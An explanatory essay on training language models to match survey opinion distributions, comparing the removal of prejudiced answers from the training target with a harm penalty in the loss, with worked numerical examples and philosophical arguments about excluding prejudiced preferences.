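# Filtering prejudiced views out of a survey target versus penalizing them during training

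## Survey answers as a training target, and the problem of prejudiced answers

Filtering and penalizing are two ways to keep a language model from voicing prejudiced opinions when its developers train it to answer opinion questions as a surveyed population does. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the continuations of a text. Given a survey question with lettered options, it assigns a probability to each letter, and researchers can compare those probabilities with the shares of people who picked each option. They began making such comparisons in the early 2020s and soon started training models to match the shares. Survey designers would like to test a questionnaire on a model before paying people to answer it. Some AI researchers also think that a model serving a public with divided opinions should reflect those divisions instead of expressing a single opinion.

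Some survey respondents give prejudiced answers, such as wanting a minority out of their neighbourhood, and a model that matches the survey will give those answers as often as they do. A developer who objects can filter the training target by deleting the prejudiced answers and dividing the remaining shares by their sum, so that they again add up to one. Or the developer can keep the full target and add a harm penalty, a term in the training loss (the number that training reduces) that grows with the probability the model gives to those answers. No published experiment seems to compare the two on survey data. Most of the evidence about their practical effects is indirect and comes from work on toxic text and simulated respondents.

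### From a questionnaire to a target

A hypothetical survey asks residents whether they should keep a certain minority out of the neighbourhood. Half strongly disagree, 30% disagree, 15% agree and 5% strongly agree. These four shares are the target distribution, p. The developer has decided, by some procedure, that the model should not voice the last two answers as its own. Those two answers are the harmful set, and their combined probability, 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, is the harmful mass.

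The numbers are invented, but the question is realistic. In most of its rounds between 1972 and 1996, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked whether white people have a right to keep Black people out of their neighbourhoods. The answers to this item, labelled *racseg*, were close to those in the example. In 1990, among people who chose one of the four answers, 53% disagreed strongly, 25% disagreed slightly, 14% agreed slightly and 8% agreed strongly (without survey weights). Agreement fell from 40% in 1972 to 12% in 1996, so a developer who trains on such an item also has to choose which year's answers to use. Milder questions are still in use. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compiled 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys, including whether men make better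 business executives than women and whether employers should put nationals before immigrants when jobs are scarce.

Getting from individual answers to p takes one step of arithmetic. Polling organizations give each respondent a weight that corrects for groups the sample has too many or too few of. The share of an answer is the total weight of the people who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered:

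p(a) = Σ wᵢ · 1(xᵢ = a) / Σ wᵢ

where xᵢ is the answer of respondent i, wᵢ is that person's weight, and 1(xᵢ = a) equals one if the person chose a and zero otherwise.

Getting a distribution of answers from a model requires a convention. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had asked its American Trends Panel. For each question, they took the model's probability for each option letter as the next piece of text, ignored every other continuation, and rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to one. The result is the model distribution, q. A model has a q even if it would most likely decline the question in conversation, because this method ignores refusals.

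### Four measures of mismatch

Training and evaluation both require a measure of how far q is from p. Four such measures are relevant here.

Forward KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) averages over the people's answers:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence is large when people often give an answer to which the model assigns little probability. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that it is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to an answer that anyone gives. It also equals the cross-entropy loss minus a constant that depends only on p. Training on single answers drawn from the population therefore has the same optimum as training on the shares themselves, which Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) rely on in *Spectrum Tuning*.

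Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the model's answers:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

The penalty is now large for giving probability to answers that are rare or absent in the survey, and small for leaving out a real answer.

Total variation distance is the smallest amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

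Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to travel along the answer scale. With the options in order and one step between neighbours, it is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, F, of the two distributions:

W(p, q) = Σ |Fₚ(i) − F_q(i)|

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it accounts for the order of the answers. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that always answers "not at all", but KL divergence and total variation give both models the same score. Santurkar and colleagues divide the Wasserstein distance by the number of steps on the scale, so that the worst possible mismatch is 1.

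Here is how the four behave on the neighbourhood question, for three made-up models (KL in natural logarithms, Wasserstein in undivided steps, answers running from strongly disagree to strongly agree):

| Model distribution | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.244 | 0.311 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 50%, 30%, 20%, 0% | infinite | 0.058 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
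| 55%, 30%, 15%, 0% | infinite | 0.052 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The second and third models both give zero probability to an answer that one resident in twenty gives. Forward KL is infinite for both, which ranks them far below uniform guessing, while the other three measures put them close to the population. Wu and Bodhwani warn that total variation distance can be small even when an answer has vanished. Only Wasserstein distance puts the model that moved the missing 5% to "agree" closer to the population than the one that moved it to the far end of the scale. Total variation is the same for both, and reverse KL is slightly lower for the model that made the longer move. All four measures treat a missing prejudiced answer like any other missing answer, so any moral judgment in the training has to come from outside the measure.

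The measures constrain one another, and *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* reviews ten of them and collects the known bounds. On a four-point scale, Wasserstein distance in steps is always between one and three times the total variation distance. A small forward KL guarantees a small total variation distance, but the table shows that a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small forward KL. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove a related bound for diversity. The chance that two independent draws give the same answer can differ between model and population by at most the square root of the forward KL.

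### SubPOP: training on the shares

The clearest example of such training is SubPOP, a dataset and method from *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025). Of its 3,362 questions, 3,229 come from Pew's panel and are used for training, and 133 come from the General Social Survey and are used only for testing. The answers are broken down for 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes under $30,000, which makes about 70,000 pairs of a group and a response distribution.

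In each training step, the prompt first identifies the group with a question and answer, such as "Which part of the United States do you currently live in?" and "South", and then gives the survey question with its lettered options. The program takes the model's probabilities for the letters, computes the forward KL from the group's real answer shares to those probabilities, and adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce it.

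The derivative of forward KL with respect to the raw score the model gives to an answer is q(a) − p(a). Training therefore lowers an answer's probability when it is above the target and raises it when it is below. Suppose a developer starts from a chat model that already gives almost no probability to "strongly agree" on the neighbourhood question. Training on the full target will raise that probability towards 5%, teaching the model to give a prejudiced answer that it previously almost never gave.

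Suh and colleagues tested on OpinionQA, whose survey waves they had kept out of the training data. For Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.173 to 0.106. Uniform guessing scores 0.178, so the untrained model was barely better than guessing. Resampling the human respondents and comparing them with the original sample gives 0.031, which is roughly the noise in the survey. Training closed a little under half of the gap between the untrained model and that noise level. (The paper prints the undivided formula, but SubPOP's figures are probably divided, because base models in Santurkar and colleagues' tests were about 0.2 away from the public on the divided scale.) On the General Social Survey questions, which a different institution wrote and fielded, the distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121.

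A developer might try to avoid prejudiced answers by training only on each group's most common answer, which will seldom be the extreme one. But this discards the minority answers, which contain most of what the model can learn. When Suh and colleagues tested this approach for accuracy, Llama-2-7B ended at 0.163, improving only about a seventh as much as it did when trained on the full shares.

Some survey training narrows the spread of opinion. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, trained models on individual answers from twelve countries in the World Values Survey, and the most accurate one kept only half of the human spread, measured by standard deviation. For Nigeria it kept 11%. Sampling with more randomness did not restore the spread. Skobelev and colleagues report the opposite for four small models on three surveys, where the diversity of answers came close to the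 human level once there was enough data. The training method probably explains much of the difference. Skobelev and colleagues used plain cross-entropy, whereas Ziaei's most accurate model came out of preference optimization, which teaches a model to rank one answer above another but does not reward matching the share of people who gave each answer. But Ziaei's cross-entropy run also lost a little spread, so the objective is unlikely to explain all of it. On the neighbourhood question, a model that collapses onto the majority answer will look unprejudiced whether or not anyone decided that the prejudiced answers were harmful.

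### What matching a population commits a model to

The aim behind SubPOP is what Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call distributional pluralism. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for any prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. The paper also describes two other aims, a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers at once and a model that users can steer to a chosen perspective. Distributional pluralism is the only one of the three that depends on how often people give each answer.

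They also concede that a model of this kind gives more common opinions more often, "even if this response is harmful". In half a sentence, they suggest that one might address this by defining a window of reasonableness, an idea borrowed from the first of the other two aims. Under that aim, an answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Top-down restrictions such as safety may also apply.

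This remedy helps less than it seems to with the neighbourhood question. One resident in five is a significant swath, so the harmful answers pass the popularity test, and only a top-down restriction that someone imposes can keep them out. The roadmap also doesn't specify what should happen to the 20% that falls outside the window, because a window is a set of answers without frequencies. Filtering and the harm penalty are two ways to handle that 20%.

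Santurkar and colleagues had expressed a similar reservation a year earlier. They give matching a group's racist views as an example of agreement that might not be desirable, and they ask developers to treat their measure as a probe and not to optimize it blindly. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also objects to the target itself, because inequality shapes opinion distributions and copying them naively may reproduce existing exclusions. In the running example, if the residents have in fact kept the minority out, a survey of residents contains hardly any of its members, and the share who strongly disagree might be higher than 50% in a fairer sample. Survey weights do not fix this, because they adjust the sample towards the existing population.

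None of this makes the full distribution useless. It does mean that one has to ask what the model is for.

### Three uses of the same model

Survey researchers want to simulate respondents by describing a person or group in a prompt and having the model answer in that voice. Suh and colleagues have in mind running pilot tests, finding groups that a survey should over-sample, and trying out an analysis before the real data arrive. Such work needs the prejudiced answers, because a pilot in which nobody gave them would mislead the person designing the neighbourhood question. Too many prejudiced answers would also mislead. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians choose that answer.

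A chat assistant, by contrast, answers in the first person when a user asks what it thinks. If it sampled from the full target, one user in five would get a segregationist opinion, without seeing the distribution it came from. This seems to help no one. Even Sorensen and colleagues say that this kind of randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

The third use is reporting public opinion. If a student asks what residents think about the minority, a good reply says that about a fifth would keep it out, and perhaps gives some of their reasons. This use needs the same 20% as the simulation, but the model states it as a fact about people without adopting the view.

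Simulation and reporting draw on the same ability to some extent. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of behavioural-science tests, found that models good at one tend to be good at the other. But the two can give very different results in a single model. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the answer percentages that models wrote out for a group with the probabilities they assigned to the option letters. GPT-4's written percentages had an average total variation distance of 0.229 from the real ones. Its letter probabilities had a distance of 0.550, worse than the 0.363 for uniform guessing. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that the most likely answer under the two methods differed on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models.

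That is encouraging for a developer who wants a model to describe a prejudice without voicing it, since the two outputs are at least partly separable. But in *BehaviorBench*, the usual order reverses for models built specifically to imitate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second at simulating distributions and last at stating them. SubPOP's loss uses only the letter probabilities, as would a filter or penalty added to it, so it does not measure how training affects the percentages the model can write out.

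## Deciding which answers count as harmful

Before a developer can filter harmful answers out of a survey target or penalize them during training, someone has to go through the questions and mark the answers that the model should not give as its own. Both methods take these marks as given, so any mistakes in them carry over.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded scores

The simplest mark is a binary label, h(y), which equals 1 if answer y belongs to the harmful set and 0 if it does not. The harmful mass of a model is then

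H(q) = Σ h(y) q(y)

A graded score, s(y), can take any value from 0 to 1. Replacing h with s gives the model's expected harm, Σ s(y) q(y), in which an answer scored 0.5 counts half as much as an answer scored 1.

On the neighbourhood question, most people would draw the line between "disagree" and "agree", and a graded score only adds the option of treating "agree" as less harmful than "strongly agree". A harder item in the World Values Survey asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). A 10 is clearly harmful, but it is unclear what a 5 means. The respondent may think that beating is sometimes acceptable, may be unsure, or may have picked the middle to get to the next question. On a strict reading, even a 2 means the respondent thinks it is sometimes justifiable.

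The share of answers that count as harmful depends heavily on the cut-off. Suppose that 70% of a population answer 1, and that the shares for 2 to 10 are 8%, 5%, 3%, 6%, 2%, 2%, 1%, 1% and 2% (again, invented numbers). If everything above 1 counts as harmful, the harmful share is 30%. It falls to 14% if the harmful set starts at 5, and to 8% if it starts at 6. A linear score, s(y) = (y − 1)/9, needs no cut-off and gives an expected harm of 0.12. But it gives the step from 1 to 2 the same weight as the step from 9 to 10, and the step from "never" to "sometimes" arguably matters most.

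Under the strict label, a filter deletes every answer from 2 to 10 and leaves a target of 100% "never", whatever the population. The developer could have written that target without a survey. The filter would also remove common opinions as well as fringe ones. The survey uses the same ten-point scale for accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties, and *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) reports that in the 2017–2022 wave, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon called it "never justifiable".

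### The argument for leaving some answers out

The usual argument for excluding some views is that a preference for denying other people equal standing has no claim to be counted when a society decides what to do. Because a model's answers influence the people who read them, the argument goes, such preferences should not shape those answers.

Kazeev and Phan support the claim about influence by pointing to scale. People use the leading models billions of times a day, for schoolwork, hiring, medical questions and personal advice, so a small push in each conversation could add up. They illustrate this with a hypothetical 1% bias towards telling users what they want to hear, and their evidence of effects on whole populations comes from social media. Neither shows that reading a segregationist answer makes anyone more supportive of segregation, so the claim is plausible but not established. Any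 influence also depends on who is reading. A survey designer who runs a thousand simulated residents through a draft questionnaire has asked for their prejudices and is unlikely to adopt them, so the argument applies mainly to chat assistants.

The claim about equal standing comes from a long dispute over utilitarianism, the view that the best policy is the one that produces the most total satisfaction. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable. Adding up everyone's satisfaction might then favour removing the minority, which is very close to what the neighbourhood question asks about. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, a chapter first published in 1986, says that some preferences are so perverse that they "forfeit any right to our respect". Adding up satisfactions does not distinguish a starving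 person's meal from a sadist's pleasure. Goodin proposes "input filters", which exclude certain classes of desires from the sum.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi would have left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes his reasoning at length. He argues that our obligations to other people rest on general goodwill, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another out of spite. In his view, someone with hostile feelings still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". Filtering a survey question by question has a similar effect. The resident who wants the minority out loses a say on that question but keeps one on taxes and schools.

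The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that if equal respect means counting everybody's preferences, ignoring some of them violates that principle by undercounting the people who hold them. Chang concedes part of this. Ronald Dworkin wanted to ignore all preferences about what other people should get, and complained that counting them was a form of double counting. Chang replies that it looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they should not count. The better defence of ignoring prejudiced preferences is that we count everyone equally because everyone matters equally, and a preference that some people should count for less contradicts that reason. This will persuade those who accept that premise, as most developers presumably do, but it gives a convinced segregationist no reason to agree.

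R.M. Hare, another utilitarian, thought it unnecessary to exclude bigoted preferences. He argued that in any realistic case the victims' suffering outweighs the bigots' satisfaction, so one can safely count both. Chang answers that one can always imagine enough bigots and few enough victims to reverse the result. He says such preferences have to be excluded entirely, because however much one discounts them, the bigots' satisfaction would still outweigh the suffering at some ratio of bigots to victims.

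A harm penalty is a discount of this kind and has a similar weakness. Suppose training minimizes forward KL plus λ times the harmful mass, with λ = 1. In the neighbourhood example, the penalty reduces the harmful mass from 20% to about 11%. In a town where 80% of residents want the minority out, it reduces the harmful mass only to 55%, so the model still gives the prejudiced answer more than half the time. The developer can raise λ for that town, but must first notice that it is too low.

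Discussing what is good for a person, Harsanyi's 1992 working paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* calls it a morally unacceptable imposition to ask competent adults to live by our values instead of their own. This seems to conflict with leaving out their dislikes, but a note in the same paper says that even if one counts a person's preferences about remote matters toward that person's own welfare, one should exclude them from the social total, "together with all other external preferences". One can accurately record what somebody wants without giving it weight in a collective decision, and a model that reports a prejudice without voicing it does roughly the same.

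Goodin would also like to see whether an objectionable preference can be corrected before anyone discards it. Harsanyi's account of informed preferences suggests one way to do this, because he thinks a person's interests depend on what that person would want with all the relevant information. A patient who asks for the wrong medicine because of a factual mistake wants the right one. A resident who wants the minority out because of a false belief about crime might similarly answer differently after learning the facts. But as Harsanyi says, nobody can observe informed preferences directly, and a survey records only the answers people actually gave, so a developer who guessed at the corrected answers would be making up data.

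The last step is the weakest. Goodin and Harsanyi were asking whose wishes a policy should satisfy, and a model that answers "strongly agree" 5% of the time does not satisfy anyone's wish to live apart from a minority. Their conclusion applies only if the model's answer is treated as something like a policy, an act that affects other people, so the argument depends on the uncertain premise about influence. Another of Chang's remarks applies more easily. He says that a utilitarian who counts other people's political opinions becomes partly a pollster, who asks what others believe to be true instead of working out what is true. A model that matches a population also reports what others believe. That is fine if the user asked for a poll, but a user who asks the model what it thinks might reasonably expect something else.

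### Immigration and a majority's religion

Even someone who accepts the whole argument still has to recognize when a multiple-choice answer expresses a preference for denying others equal standing. The World Values Survey asks what the government should do about people from other countries coming to work. The possible answers are to let anyone come, let people come while jobs are available, place strict limits on numbers, or prohibit it altogether. A separate question asks which groups on a list, including immigrants, the respondent would not like as neighbours. Naming immigrants is fairly clear evidence of hostility. Choosing strict limits is more ambiguous, because a person may do so out of dislike for foreigners or concern about wages and housing.

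Dworkin illustrated the same ambiguity with the example of a segregated law school. A white applicant might favour segregation because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one. Chang thinks that xenophobic preferences should not count as reasons for restricting immigration, but the letter of a survey option doesn't show why a respondent chose it, so a binary label has to treat everyone who chose "strict limits" alike.

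A graded score can do a little better. With individual survey records, a developer could calculate what share of the people who chose "strict limits" also named immigrants as unwanted neighbours, and use that as the score. If the share were 30%, the answer would get 0.3. This still treats the other 70% as guilty by association, but it at least quantifies the doubt. Dworkin saw a similar problem in elections, where a ballot mixes personal and external preferences that nobody can separate afterwards. He proposed leaving the ballots alone and using individual rights to limit what a majority may do with its votes. A harm penalty also leaves the data alone and acts on the result, but unlike a right, it is not meant to be absolute.

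A developer also has to decide how wide the exclusion should be. Some people want employers to put nationals before immigrants when jobs are scarce, and many of them are probably motivated by sympathy with their own group rather than malice towards another. Harsanyi's list of antisocial feelings would not exclude this preference. Dworkin's test would, and Chang agrees with him that such partiality should not influence public policy. But Chang points out that the test also excludes preferences that come from egalitarian theories of justice, so a developer who applied it to a survey would have to mark some people's support for redistribution as harmful, which seems much too broad. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker suggested excluding an external preference only when it denies the inherent equality or worth of persons, which is roughly the version in the argument above.

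Baker's version still does not clearly settle whether a religious objection to homosexuality denies anyone equal standing. Kazeev and Phan cite the 2018–2019 Arab Barometer, which found that acceptance of homosexuality ranged from 5% to 26% across the Arab countries it surveyed. Many of those who reject it would give a religious reason. Larry Alexander, another legal scholar whom Chang discusses, observes that a person can believe heterosexuality is the only moral form of sexuality without believing that men and women differ in moral worth, though he still calls the preference intrinsically immoral. A believer might similarly condemn what gay people do while insisting that they matter as much as anyone else.

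Following John Stuart Mill, Chang distinguishes between how people want to live and what they would force on others. This distinction works well for questions about force. Kazeev and Phan also cite a Pew survey in which majorities in several Muslim-majority countries supported religious penalties that include death for leaving Islam, an answer that clearly counts as harmful by this standard. But an answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable doesn't show whether the respondent would punish anyone for it, so labeling that answer requires guessing at something the survey did not ask.

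The size of the majority does not affect any of these tests, although it would count in the answer's favour under the window of reasonableness in Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap. However, a mistake is more serious when the majority is larger. If the label covers every answer except acceptance, then in the least accepting country a filter removes 95% of the target and multiplies the rest by twenty.

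### An openly stated floor

Kazeev and Phan would still override such majorities. They object to using distributional pluralism to reproduce "the precise frequency of misogyny" in a population, and they say that a model encoding every group's typical view of women or outsiders "gives bias a menu". They note that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that accommodates this belief endorses physically punishing children, which the companies building it publicly disavow.

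Kazeev and Phan propose a floor that no population's preferences can lower. They say developers should train for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law. Above the floor, models should adapt to local conventions and present the range of reasonable views on real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. Because they accept that people will dispute where the floor lies, they want developers to publish it in numbered versions with reasons, and to let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

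An obvious objection is that this floor comes from one culture, the post-Enlightenment West, but is presented as if it belonged to none. Kazeev and Phan admit that any defence they give belongs to a tradition, but they answer that each part of the floor has a standard outside popular opinion. The accuracy of a statement depends on the facts, and the competence of advice depends on its outcomes.

This argument supports the floor better than it supports Kazeev and Phan's own examples. They write that values such as gender roles have no outside standard of this kind. They also count a value among the legitimate trade-offs if no outside standard shows one side to be correct and a model could encode either side without breaching the floor. Accuracy can exclude the claim that men make better business executives, because that claim is at least partly factual, but it hardly applies to the opinion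 that a wife should obey her husband. The rule of law excludes wife-beating where it is a crime, but Kazeev and Phan report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. (Competence might cover that case, because one can measure how the children fare.) To exclude the rest, a developer needs something like the premise about equal standing, a moral commitment that their floor does not list. Their demand for openness is easier to defend than their choice of what the floor contains.

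Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to be open about safety boundaries in a way that outsiders can check. They argue that because any such boundary removes probability from some answers, researchers should report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether it suppresses some populations disproportionately. They also want researchers to state whether they are estimating the human distribution or deliberately transforming it. Filtering and the harm penalty both transform it, so a developer who uses either should not describe the result simply as matching the population.

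A developer can easily check for disproportionate suppression by computing the harmful mass of each group's target and printing the figures side by side. Labeling every answer except acceptance of homosexuality as harmful would remove about three quarters of the answers in the most accepting Arab Barometer country and nearly all of them in the least accepting. Such a gap does not show that the label is wrong, since any sensible label for endorsing wife-beating will remove more answers in a region where more people endorse it. But the figures let the people concerned see how much of their opinion the developer has removed, and who decided to remove it.

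### When the label is wrong

Some labels will be wrong, as they often are in toxicity training, and the two methods respond differently to the error. Suppose the four answers to the immigration question have shares of 10%, 45%, 35% and 10%. The developer marks "strict limits" and "prohibit" as harmful, then later decides that "strict limits" was mislabeled. The penalty columns give the distribution that minimizes forward KL plus λ times the harmful mass.

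| Answer | Target | Filter, correct label | Filter, wrong label | Penalty, wrong label, λ = 1 | Penalty, wrong label, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let anyone come | 10% | 11% | 18% | 13% | 16% |
| While jobs are available | 45% | 50% | 82% | 61% | 74% |
| Strict limits | 35% | 39% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Prohibit | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 2% |

The filter deletes an opinion that more than a third of the population holds. The penalty shrinks it by an amount the developer can choose, but never to zero, because forward KL would then be infinite. With a binary label, the penalty shrinks both marked answers by the same factor, so the setting that preserves a good part of "strict limits" also leaves the model outputting "prohibit" 6% of the time. With a graded score, the developer can penalize them differently, for example by giving "prohibit" a score of 1 and "strict limits" a score of 0.3. A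 filter can imitate this by keeping a fraction 1 − s(y) of each answer before rescaling, but then it no longer deletes the doubtful answers, as filtering was meant to.

The methods differ less when the developer misses a harmful answer. If the developer in the neighbourhood example marks only "strongly agree" as harmful and overlooks "agree", the filter raises "agree" from 15% to 15.8%, because the deleted probability is redistributed among the remaining answers. A penalty with λ = 1 raises it to 15.4%.

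The filter's mistakes are easier to find than a penalty's. An answer that people give but the model never gives appears as a zero in a table of results, though someone who checks only a summary score, such as total variation distance, may miss it. With a penalty, if the model gives "strict limits" 20% of the time and survey respondents give it 35% of the time, the cause could be a bad label, too little training data or a model that was never good at the question.

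## Removing harmful answers from the target and renormalizing

Once a developer has marked the harmful answers, the filtering itself is simple. If m is the harmful mass of the target, the filtered target is

p′(a) = (1 − h(a)) p(a) / (1 − m)

The developer then trains on p′ as on any other survey target. On the neighbourhood question m is 0.20, so "strongly disagree" rises from 50% to 62.5%, "disagree" rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the two prejudiced answers fall to 0%. If the training data consist of individual answers instead of shares, deleting the marked answers and training on the rest has the same effect.

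A developer can also remove harmful answers in stages. Removing only "strongly agree" leaves 52.6%, 31.6% and 15.8%, and then removing "agree" gives 62.5% and 37.5%, the same result as removing both at once. The developer can therefore add answers to the harmful set later without going back to the survey. But taking an answer out of the set requires the original shares, which can't be recovered from p′.

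### The closest distribution with no harmful answers

The developer could remove the 20% in other ways, such as moving all of it to "disagree" or splitting it evenly between the two remaining answers. The main argument for dividing by 1 − m is that it changes the population's distribution as little as possible when the change is measured by reverse KL.

The proof is short. Let q be any distribution with no harmful mass. On every answer that q includes, p(a) equals (1 − m) p′(a), so

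KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) ln( q(a) / ((1 − m) p′(a)) ) = KL(q‖p′) − ln(1 − m)

The last term does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The smallest possible value is therefore −ln(1 − m), and only p′ reaches it. On the neighbourhood question that minimum is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. Moving the whole 20% to "disagree" would give 0.255.

Forward KL can't be used to choose among these distributions, because it is infinite for all of them. The result also depends on ignoring the order of the answers. Under Wasserstein distance, which takes order into account, moving all the removed probability to "disagree" is a smaller change than renormalizing. The proof compares only ways of removing the harmful answers and doesn't show that they should be removed.

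A second argument for filtering, which does not depend on any measure of distance, is that it keeps the ratios between the remaining answers. "Strongly disagree" is still five thirds as common as "disagree", for example. The filtered distribution is the only one without harmful answers that keeps all of these ratios. It shows the opinions of the residents who did not give a harmful answer, and a developer can accurately describe it that way.

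Researchers had already used the same construction to control what language models write. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) applied yes-or-no constraints to a model's output, such as whether the text contained a particular word or whether a classifier judged it very positive. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call the filtered distribution the "gold model" and state the minimum-KL property for constraints of this kind. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply the construction to mathematical proofs, removing the wrong proofs from a model's distribution and keeping the relative probabilities of the correct ones. In their toy example, a model gives three answers with probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, a checker rejects the middle one, and the target becomes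 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

The same mathematics applies to surveys, but some of the justification does not. A proof checker can establish that a proof is wrong, and discarding the proof leaves no one unrepresented. Discarding a survey answer removes a respondent's view from the target, and rescaling then gives that respondent's weight to the remaining answers.

### Who replaces the missing respondents

Suppose 1,000 residents answered the survey, each with a weight of 1. Filtering removes the 200 who agreed or strongly agreed and raises the weight of each of the other 800 to 1.25. This is equivalent to replacing the 200 with 125 copies of residents who strongly disagreed and 75 copies of residents who disagreed.

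Survey weights also let some respondents stand in for others, but the polling organization has to guess what the missing people think. The developer already knows what the 200 think, and that the copies think the opposite. If the 200 had to choose between the two remaining answers, most would probably pick "disagree", the milder one. The filtered target instead counts most of them as strongly opposed to segregation, which makes the town look more tolerant than it would if its prejudiced residents had kept quiet.

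Filtering works question by question, so the 200 are still in the target for any question about minorities where the developer did not mark answers as harmful. A model trained on the whole survey therefore learns from a slightly different population on each question. It might never support keeping the minority out, but still oppose a law against discrimination in house sales as often as the real residents do.

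A more consistent method is to drop the people instead of their answers, but this affects unrelated questions. Suppose 70% of the 200 oppose a tax increase, compared with 45% of everyone else. The true figure for the town is 50%, but the target becomes 45% once the 200 are dropped. Filtering on more questions also removes more people. If each of ten questions had a harmful share of 20%, and the harmful answers were independent of one another, only about 107 of the 1,000 residents would remain. Prejudiced answers tend to come from the same people, so the real loss would be smaller, but the target for every question would still describe an unusual subset of the town. Dropping people also requires individual records. The SubPOP files contain only each group's answer shares, so a developer who uses them can filter answers but not respondents.

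### A routine example: "Refused"

Survey researchers often drop answers, usually without controversy. Many of the Pew questions in OpinionQA offer "Refused" as the last option. Santurkar and colleagues leave it out when they measure the distance between people and models, because it has no place on an ordered scale, and compare refusal rates separately. They keep hedging options such as "Neither", which are also hard to order, and place them at the middle of the scale.

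Refusals are treated less uniformly in SubPOP. In Suh and colleagues' training example, "Refused" is option E, and the model gives it a probability along with the other four options. *Dataset Card for SubPOP*, by Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, describes released files in which each group's answer shares add up to one and the refusal rate is in a separate field. Anyone can restore the refusals by multiplying the shares by one minus the refusal rate and adding "Refused" at its recorded rate. The same practice would suit harmful answers, because storing m and the deleted shares with the filtered target would let other people check or undo the filter.

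Small mistakes are easy to make when renormalizing. The prompt that Suh and colleagues print for a comparison method contains three sample answer distributions that include "Refused". The shares in each distribution add up to between 1.016 and 1.019, which is too far from one to be rounding error, so the rescaling probably went slightly wrong.

Refusals make up about 1% of answers in those samples, a twentieth of what the neighbourhood filter removes. Dropping them multiplies the shares of the other answers by about 1.01, and even a bad assumption about what the refusers think would barely change the target.

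If the developer keeps "Refused" and filters out the harmful answers, renormalizing scales up the refusals along with the other remaining answers. When 20% of a group's answers are harmful, a 1% refusal rate rises only to 1.25%. But if 95% were harmful, it would rise to 20%, and a model that matched the filtered target would decline to answer one time in five. A developer who wants to avoid this has to drop "Refused" before filtering or hold its share fixed.

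### Filtering before or after pooling groups

If the population contains several groups, the result depends on whether the developer filters before or after combining them. Suppose half the residents are old and half are young, with these answers:

| | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older residents | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Younger residents | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Whole town | 40% | 30% | 30% |
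| Town, pooled and then filtered | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Town, filtered within each group and then pooled | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% |

If the developer pools the groups before filtering, the older residents contribute 25 of the 70 percentage points that remain, so their weight falls from 50% to 35.7%. Filtering and renormalizing within each group before pooling keeps their weight at 50%. In general, pooling first gives a group with weight w and harmful mass m a new weight proportional to w(1 − m).

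Pooling the groups before filtering treats all surviving respondents equally and, by the proof above, gives the distribution closest to the town as a whole. But older residents who gave acceptable answers then lose influence as a group because others their age gave harmful ones. Filtering within each group before pooling avoids this by counting each surviving older resident twice and each surviving younger one about 1.1 times. It also minimizes KL over the joint distribution of groups and answers if each group must keep its share of the population. The minimum is then 0.399, the average of the groups' separate minimums, compared with 0.357 when the group shares can change.

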